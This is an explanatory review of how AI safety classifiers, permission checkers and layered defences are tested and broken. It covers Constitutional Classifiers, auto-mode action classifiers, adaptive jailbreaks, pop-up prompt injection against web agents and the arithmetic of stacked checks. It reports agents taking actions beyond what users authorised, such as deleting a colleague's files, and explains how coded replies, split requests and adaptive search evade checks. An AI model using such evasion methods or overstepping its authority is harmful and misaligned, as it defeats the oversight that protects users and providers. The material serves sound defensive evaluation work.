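The input classifier had a matching weakness, because it relied on a harmful request being recognisable before the model responded. Attackers split the request into harmless-looking pieces, scattered them through a longer text and left the model to put them together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of attack on the 2025 design. Sharma and colleagues had partly foreseen the first kind and trained the input classifier to block requests that set up a code. But the output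 check then depends on the input check catching the code.

These disguises also make the model's answers worse. On a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore still receive bad advice. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that somebody could find a third that lowers the score even less.

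### Where to set the threshold

A classifier with a lower threshold catches more harmful replies but also blocks more harmless ones. Keyword filters have the same trade-off, but a classifier's developer can adjust it by changing one number.

Harmful and legitimate content are hard to separate in biology. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a system that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier.

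In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution, which cut these diversions by about 85%. Better training can reduce false positives without letting more harm through, whereas raising the threshold can't. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction was achieved without missing more of them. The company also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

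How wide that margin has to be depends partly on what attackers can learn. Anthropic at first hid another set of Fable 5 safeguards from users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. Anthropic apologised for hiding the safeguards and made them visible.

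### The first version

In the original red-teaming, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most forbidden requests in a domain. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours on ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report appeared to, but a programming error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply.

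This prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. A system that refuses that much should be hard to break, so we can learn little from this result about how hard it would be to break a system that users would tolerate.

The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. In a test with a fixed set of attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. A version that covered all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of traffic.

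In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, again with questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a would-be poisoner could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in normal use it could have responded to the attacks it saw. Still, a 4.4% success rate in a static test hadn't ruled out an attack that worked on every question.

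### Judging the whole exchange

The January 2026 successor deals with coded replies by using an "exchange classifier" that reads both sides of the conversation. It checks the request first, then checks the reply alongside the request, in batches, as the model writes it. A reply about food flavourings looks much more suspicious when the request has defined that term as code.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting serious vulnerabilities. They defined a serious vulnerability as an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

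| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Per query, attackers found less than half as many serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier as in the separate classifiers, but the counts are very small. At the separate classifiers' rate, 226,000 queries would have turned up about four vulnerabilities, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The stronger reason to judge the whole exchange is that it removes a known cause of failure. The time attackers needed also favors the exchange classifier. Four attacks on the separate classifiers got answers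 to all the questions in at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers added a cascade. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes whatever looks suspicious, about a tenth of the total, to a better one. The first classifier doesn't block any requests itself, so many false alarms are acceptable.

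The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe. While a language model writes, it produces large sets of internal numbers called activations. The probe turns these into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

where $\psi$ is the list of activations, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then blends the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight. The blend works better than either one because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic puts the extra computing cost at about 1%.

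In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the final system is stronger than the cascade. At the cascade's rate of vulnerabilities per query, the final system's 198,000 queries would have produced at most one vulnerability about half the time. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but outside experts did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the website of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, describes the same cascade as "production-grade" and mentions only the unsuccessful attacks.

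The fall in refusals is smaller under a fairer comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop by comparing the new rate of 0.05% with the original system's 0.38% from 2025. When the researchers rebuilt the original design for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of traffic. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, while the computation required fell by more than 96%.

### What a single flag is worth

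Most of a keyword filter's alarms can be false because harmful requests are rare, and the same can happen to a classifier with a far lower false-positive rate. Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. It then flags 95 harmful exchanges and about 500 harmless ones, so the chance that a flagged exchange is harmful is

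$$\frac{0.95 \times 100}{0.95 \times 100 + 0.0005 \times 999{,}900} \approx 16\%$$

If 10,000 of the million exchanges were harmful, the same classifier, with the same error rates, would be right about 95% of its flags. So a developer can't work out how likely a flag is to be correct without some idea of how common the harm is.

A flag that is right one time in six may be good enough to stop a reply, since a harmless user can rephrase the question. It would be a poor reason to close an account, because five innocent people would lose theirs for each guilty one. Waiting for a second flag helps, but less than one might expect, because false alarms fall repeatedly on some users, such as a biology teacher who may set off the same one every week.

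### Why agents are harder to judge than chatbots

A chatbot's dangerous answer is usually dangerous in any context. With an agent, the danger can lie in a sequence of actions, as when the office agent opens the salary spreadsheet and then emails a stranger.

In *AgentHazard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built 2,653 test cases in which each step looks like routine work but the steps together do harm. They gave the steps to four publicly available safety classifiers. No classifier flagged more than 5% of the cases when given only the first step. With all the steps, the best flagged 27% and the other three flagged 15 to 17%.

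Showing a classifier more of the sequence helps, but it didn't help enough in this test. The three weaker classifiers came from one family, and the largest did no better than one that was less than a tenth its size. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that the training examples were the problem. That seems likely, so a classifier trained on agents' work might do much better. All four classifiers also read only the planned steps, not what an agent did with them.

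An action can also do more than its description suggests. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a particular tool, which also overwrote the project's source code. In another case, a requested database update deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands, although the test used a substitute model as the classifier. Each command was exactly what the user had asked for, so reading the request and the command could not have revealed the damage.

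### Error rates for classifiers that judge actions

Anthropic's 2026 account of auto mode gives the most detailed published figures. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because an agent can produce persuasive reasons for a bad action, and the results of tool calls, because they may contain planted instructions. The classifier did worse at catching overeager actions when it read those as well. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

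The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about what the first flags. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also let more harm through. On 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

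The 17% miss rate is about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample is small because someone had to notice an agent doing something dangerous in real work. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the project's shared history, which the request didn't cover. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change worth its side effects. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, and arguably a step back for people who review each action carefully.

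The classifier did better in later tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it and recommended changes. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Part of the improvement was on attacks Anthropic never had access to, so it probably didn't come only from memorising examples.

One test of prompt injection can't show what the classifier added. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but with auto mode off and no other safeguards, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against recent Claude models, which is less than one in 720. Nearly all the resistance must have come from the models. The attacks were also a fixed set optimised against an older Claude model.

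Anthropic also mentions that the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, and offers this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. With a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless tool calls has a 10% chance of containing a false alarm. A mistaken block does less harm here than in a chat, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

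### Limits that nobody wrote down

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test requests deliberately left the agent's authority unclear. Auto mode approved most of the actions that went too far, and many others never reached the classifier. Anthropic lets an agent edit files inside the project without a check, reasoning that the user can review and undo those edits.

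*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) tests three products on the same 128 maintenance tasks. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files. The agent proposes to also delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

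| Test | Out-of-bounds or dangerous actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real staff sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Yang and colleagues, Claude Code | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
| Yang and colleagues, Codex | 93% of 84 | 10% of 116 |
| Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code | 80% of 35 | 31% of 49 |

These figures can't be used to rank the products, since each checker judged the actions of its own agent. None of the three checkers was significantly more likely to block an out-of-bounds action than a permitted one. The first row differs from the rest largely because most of a programmer's day is ordinary work that any checker would approve, while the tasks in the other rows all involve cancelling, restarting or deleting something.

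Of the 143 out-of-bounds actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in the results of earlier tool calls, so no reader could have known the rule. Missing such an action can still be an error, because Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked the deletion of a colleague's files even without a rule against it.

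Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and had the checkers judge the same actions again. Misses fell to between 8% and 26%, and false blocks to 2 or 3%. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be. Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences included, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

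A stronger model did not remove the need for clear limits. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker for Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but the model had refused to answer any of the 197 questions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Some errors remained after the limits were clear. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

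Other errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while its owner's name appears in the result of an earlier search. With the limits stated but no tool results, a set of models using a common procedure missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations, compared with 4% when the results were included. Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive those results. Including them would help it identify the job's owner, but would also let a stranger put text in front of the classifier. Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone does.

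## What happens when the attacker adapts, and does stacking checks help?

Most of the error rates so far come from static tests, in which evaluators test a check on a fixed set of attacks or actions and count how many get through. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular check, tries something, looks at the result and revises the attempt. A check can score very well on a static test and still fail against almost every adaptive attack. The usual response is to add another check, which helps, but often much less than you would expect from multiplying the error rates.

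### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key should have to be secret, since an army can change a key far more easily than it can replace a cipher. When security researchers evaluate a defence, they still follow this principle and assume that the attacker knows its design.

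Keyword filters and denylists do badly under that assumption because they have no key, so anyone who knows the list knows everything that makes it work. Many denylists are public, as Chen and Lin's collection from GitHub shows, and a patient user can work out much of a hidden list from its refusals. Classifiers are less exposed, because knowing how developers trained one doesn't directly reveal what it misses. An attacker can still find those gaps by testing different inputs.

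Static tests usually use attacks that weren't tailored to the defence. Most were written earlier to beat other systems, and the developer may even have trained the defence on the same or very similar attacks.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed that the answer was harmful. Six fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive attack, in which another model rewrote each request in response to the target's replies, succeeded on 8.5% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

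These rates aren't quite comparable, because Franco counted each of the six disguises as a separate attempt. But even if every success with a static disguise had involved a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive attack was therefore at least eight times as successful against Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as successful against Fable 5.

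An attack doesn't have to be adaptive to work. Against the newer Fable 5.1, rewording each request persuasively, without seeing any replies, succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the adaptive search. So a static test can be informative if its attacks are good. But developers are most likely to have already defended against the best-known attacks.

### What happened to image classifiers

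*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that machine-learning researchers had already learned this lesson from image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Simple variants of known attacks regularly broke the many defences that researchers published against such images.

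In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. An attacker could search for an image that fooled both the classifier and the detector, so the detector only added a second condition to the search.

In 2018, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained why some defences had looked strong. Many attacks use the classifier's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the answer. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the classifier's errors. The standard attacks then failed, but an attack adapted to the defence could still find the errors.

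Developers did make image classifiers more robust by searching for new attacks during training and training the classifier on whatever they found. This protected it against the types of attack they had searched for. Training on a fixed collection of attacks did not work nearly as well.

Nasr and colleagues think research on language models has since gone backwards. Many developers test their defences on old collections of jailbreaks or run a general-purpose attack without adapting it.

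### Twelve defences under attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published adaptive attacks on twelve defences. They used four kinds of search. The first followed gradients, as the attacks on image classifiers had. The second trained a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for better ones. The third kept the most promising attacks and had a model vary them. The fourth was a public contest with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the researchers chose the search they thought most likely to succeed.

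| Type of defence | Idea behind it | Earlier result | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt (3) | Emphasise the trusted request, or add a warning | About 1% for two of them | Above 95% for those two, up to 98% for the third |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teach the model to resist similar attacks | 2% for one | 96% for that one, 100% for the others |
| Separate detectors (4) | Have a small classifier flag attacks | – | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
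| Secret checks (2) | Run a hidden test that the attacker doesn't know about | Near zero for one | The attacks bypassed one in every case and the other in up to 95% |

Most of the twelve had originally reported success rates near zero. The detectors included a commercial product, Google's Model Armor.

The search beat one of the secret checks 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew the design. By this rough measure, secrecy prevented about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is useful but not enough to rely on.

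On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people were trying and only one had to succeed, so this doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the program.

The study shows that these defences can fail, but not how few resources an attacker would need. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power. When they attacked the detectors, they also had access to each detector's confidence score, which an outsider often doesn't. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the detector at 71% isn't necessarily better than the ones above 90%. Most of the twelve defences were research prototypes or small classifiers, tested one at a time, so the results are weaker evidence about a large company's combined safeguards.

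### Web agents and misleading pop-ups

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extends this to agents that use websites. Its 360 test pages contained ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired. Each pop-up's button led to a fake login page, a request for permissions or a harmful download, but the destination appeared only in the page's code. Some agents worked from screenshots alone, while others also received a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could revise the pop-up over ten rounds.

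Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. But the fixed pages had already succeeded against 89% to 92% of undefended agents, and most of the defences barely changed that rate, so an attacker didn't need to adapt to them.

Adapting the attack had the clearest effect on SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious screenshots. For agents that had the list of buttons, SnapGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attack pages to 15.9%, but adaptive attacks raised the rate to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a check on the page's visual complexity. Many of the fixed pages happened to set off that check because they had plain borders, which an attacker could easily change.

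The researchers also retrained another detector on their attack pages. It then stopped every attack, but its false alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for one type of agent and 77% for the other. The comparison used the success rates of fixed attack pages as its baseline, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the detector would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

Both types of agent ran on a fairly small open model, which may fall for such pop-ups more often than the models in commercial products. At least one new defence has also held up better against attacks designed to evade it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, built a detector that follows how a model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. It caught 85% of the attacks they designed to evade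 it, whereas similar attacks cut earlier detectors' detection rates to almost nothing. Schneier's law applies to this result, though, because the detector's inventors ran the test themselves.

### Telling the model to behave

Instructions to the model are the easiest defence to add, and researchers have developed more careful versions than "ignore instructions in documents". Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model working on that request.

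Prompt sandwiching is designed for planted text that distracts the model from the user's task. It offers little protection when the planted text appears to be part of that task. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeeded when prompt-based defences were in place and the kinds that succeeded without them.

In the web-agent tests, three published warnings didn't help even against the fixed pages. Attacks succeeded against 89.3% of undefended agents that had the list of buttons, and against 89.4% to 93.7% of those with a warning. Agents that saw only screenshots did slightly worse with the warnings. Worked examples of suspicious pop-ups helped some agents, cutting the attack success rate from 92% to 37%, but adaptive attacks raised it back to 70%.

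*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports more encouraging results for jailbreaks. The experiments tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 300 kinds of harmful request. In the static test, the attacker had one prepared prompt per request. In the adaptive test, the attacker was another model, which had ten attempts and could read each reply. The layered defence combined spotlighting and a safety reminder with a final check, in which the model reread its own answer outside the conversation and judged whether it was harmful.

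| Defence | Qwen, static | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, static | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Safety reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

A one- or two-sentence reminder cut the adaptive attacker's success against Llama by about two-thirds, but it also made the model refuse 22.8% of harmless requests chosen to sound dangerous, up from 8.0%. Such instructions can be worth adding, as long as nobody relies on them to stop attacks.

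The static test couldn't show which instruction was better for Llama. Spotlighting and the reminder were practically tied on the prepared prompts, but the adaptive attacker beat spotlighting almost twice as often as it beat the reminder.

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls such instructions "Pretty Please" prompts and compares the model to a doughnut with a security gap in the middle. Safety training may narrow that gap, but it still leaves only one layer of defence.

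### Trying again

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, as in the earlier example of an attacker inventing new variants, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A program can easily make 500 attempts, so a check that stops 99% of attempts may offer very little protection against someone who can keep trying.

Repeated attempts can help an attacker more than seeing the model's replies does. Bayoumi and colleagues gave their attacker ten attempts at each of 100 requests without showing it the replies. It beat the layered defence on 41 requests, compared with 48 when it could read the replies and 11 in the static test. So most of the gap between the static and adaptive results came from having ten attempts.

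In practice, success rates rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. The table compares actual prompt injection success rates with those expected from independent attempts. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat and are for the model working through a graphical interface without added safeguards.

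| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. If task $i$ has a chance $p_i$ of failing at each attempt, the share of tasks that have failed after $n$ attempts is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^n$. This is never higher than the figure calculated from the average chance, and it can be far lower. For example, if a tenth of the tasks fail 47% of the time and the others never fail, the average for one attempt is 4.7%, but the share of tasks that fail can't exceed 10% however many attempts the attacker makes.

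A single-attempt rate therefore doesn't show a buyer whether a persistent attacker will succeed. The rate after many attempts is more useful, and it varies with the agent's task. In a restricted coding environment, the same Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts.

Developers have made progress in protecting agents from hijacking. In March, Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reported a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents, and all 13 leading models failed at least once. By July, Opus 5 had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures in 129 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and an attacker who found one of the remaining weaknesses could reuse it.

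### The arithmetic of layers

If one check isn't enough, the natural next step is to add more. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general case that no single technique is good enough but several redundant ones can make failure much less likely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

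Suppose an agent has three checks, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, an attack gets past all three with probability

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.1\%$$

If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the last two checks add nothing. The share of attacks that get through can therefore differ by a factor of 100, even when each check's own miss rate stays the same.

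For two checks with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the exact share of attacks that pass both is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2$$

where $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ is the standard deviation of check $i$'s misses and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two checks' misses. The correlation is 0 when knowing that one check missed an attack tells us nothing about the other. With two 10% miss rates, 1% of attacks pass both checks at a correlation of 0, 5.5% at 0.5 and 10% at 1.

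Stacking checks also increases false alarms, because a harmless request has to pass every check. If each of three checks independently blocks 2% of harmless requests, together they block 5.9%. Independent checks are better at stopping attacks, but together they block more harmless requests than checks that tend to make the same mistakes.

### Which checks fail together

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Chenglin Yang, 2026) measured how strongly the failures of different checks on agents' actions correlate. It tested four language-model judges and a set of 174 denylist-style text patterns on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation of about 0.43.

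The patterns missed 13.4% on their own, more than either of those judges. But the patterns and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. That 1.3% is only seven actions, so the estimate is rough. Still, a pattern matcher compares characters and a language model responds to meaning, so it makes sense that they would have different weaknesses.

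How well a check performed alone was a poor predictor of how much it added to other checks. When Yang gave the patterns extra rules for cloud services, their miss rate fell by about a fifth, but the rules caught nothing that a group of three judges missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of the actions alone, still caught a few that the judges missed. A simple denylist can therefore be worth keeping alongside a classifier, even if it would be nearly useless without one.

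None of this involved an adaptive attacker. Yang notes that someone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The developers had also tuned the patterns on some of the test actions. On a separate collection covering other kinds of work, the patterns missed 52.9%.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around an older open model against adaptive attacks. Without safeguards, the main attack succeeded 74% of the time. A separate classifier cut this to 3%, while a method that takes a vote over several altered copies of the prompt cut it only to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference, so nearly all the protection came from one of the seven layers. A different attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, then got past that classifier 19% of the time.

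Multiplying the safeguards' individual results made the full stack look better than it was. The predicted attack success rate was too low wherever the data allowed a clear comparison. The individual results also implied that the stack would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

Some of the shared failures have little to do with the safeguards, because certain harmful requests are easier to get answered and tend to succeed whatever the defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model, and successes in the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had failures that were measurably more correlated than that.

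The results from Bayoumi and colleagues need the same caution. They report that 73% of the requests that beat spotlighting on Qwen also beat the safety reminder, and take this as a sign that the two share a weakness. But the reminder failed on 60% of all requests, so we would expect an overlap of about 60% by chance. Their evidence from adding layers is stronger. In the static test, spotlighting alone let 20.3% of attacks through, and combining it with the reminder reduced this only to 18.3%. Adding the check on the answer cut it to 9.7%. Spotlighting and the reminder both depend on the model obeying instructions while it reads the attacker's text, whereas the final check takes only the answer as input.

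Their first design failed for another reason. A classifier checked each request, and the defence was applied only if the request seemed risky. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Because the defence was never applied to requests the classifier had passed, the two components didn't provide two chances to catch an attack. The same is true of any system in which a quick first check decides which requests reach a better one.

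### What it costs to break a model

Even when layers fail together, they can make an attack take more time and resources. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That increase will discourage casual attackers, but probably not determined criminals. Davies also said that every system tested had eventually failed.

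In July 2026, the non-profit research group FAR.AI compared four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to spend. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the method:

1. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums.
2. They combined these into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.
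3. They tried every attack on a small sample of harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. Attacks that worked on at least half the requests in a domain went on to a larger sample.
4. They tested the survivors on all 72 requests in that domain. An attack that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
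|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

About one random combination in 16 worked against Grok 4.5, which explains the low price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports a cost of $24 for cyberattacks alone. These prices apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

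The counts are probably too low, because in a sample that people checked, the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successes and counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The graders looked at whether answers were detailed and relevant, but not whether they were correct.

All 1,500 attacks were static, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise an attack in response to the target. Fable 5 was one of the two models that resisted these fixed attacks, but Franco's adaptive search succeeded on 5.0% of requests to it. The two results are compatible because Franco counted single harmful answers across a much wider range of subjects, while FAR.AI looked for one attack that works on most requests in a dangerous field.

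Timm and colleagues attribute the strength of the two best models to more than a year of work on layered defences. That is plausible, but their comparison can't prove it, because they attacked finished products without switching off any layers. Sharma and colleagues did compare a model with and without classifiers, and found that the classifiers cut the success rate of a fixed set of attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

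There is similar evidence for prompt injection. VentureBeat reported that added safeguards reduced an adaptive attacker's success rate against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment from 7.03% to 2.09% per attempt. For Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface, safeguards cut the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is a useful reduction but did not stop most persistent attacks.

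Making attacks harder helps more when the attacker can't switch to an easier target. Someone who wants a particular company's customer records has to attack that company's agent. But someone looking for instructions to make a weapon can use whichever capable model is easiest to break, so strong safeguards on one model may only send that person to another.

### Watching more than one attempt

Layers also make persistent attackers easier to notice, because a failed attempt can leave a record. UK AISI, the government institute where Davies works, reports that automated search has beaten deployed classifiers but triggered many flags in the process, which is a reason to monitor across attempts.

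Counting flags per account separates attackers from ordinary users much better than judging each flag alone. Suppose an attack works once in 100 attempts and every failure triggers a flag. The attacker will collect about 99 flags for each success. A harmless user who sends 1,000 messages to a classifier with a 0.05% false-positive rate will collect half a flag on average. If the provider suspends accounts at the tenth flag, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding before losing an account, and would need ten or eleven accounts on average to succeed once.

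In practice, the separation is less clean. Attackers can spread their attempts over many accounts, and some harmless users, such as the biology teacher, trigger flags regularly. Some attempts may also fail without triggering a flag, for instance when the model gives a useless answer that no check classifies as harmful.

Attackers may also practise on a system that nobody is monitoring, then use the attack on another. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues took pop-ups they had refined against one agent and showed them to agents running on two other models, the pop-ups succeeded 84% to 95% of the time without further changes. But those agents may have been easy to fool anyway, since the unrefined pop-ups had worked so well on the original agent. Jailbreaks transferred much less readily in tests by Bayoumi and colleagues, who took attacks that beat a defended Qwen model, tried each one once on Llama,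 and found that only 7% worked. Practising on another system seems to help most when it shares a weakness with the target.

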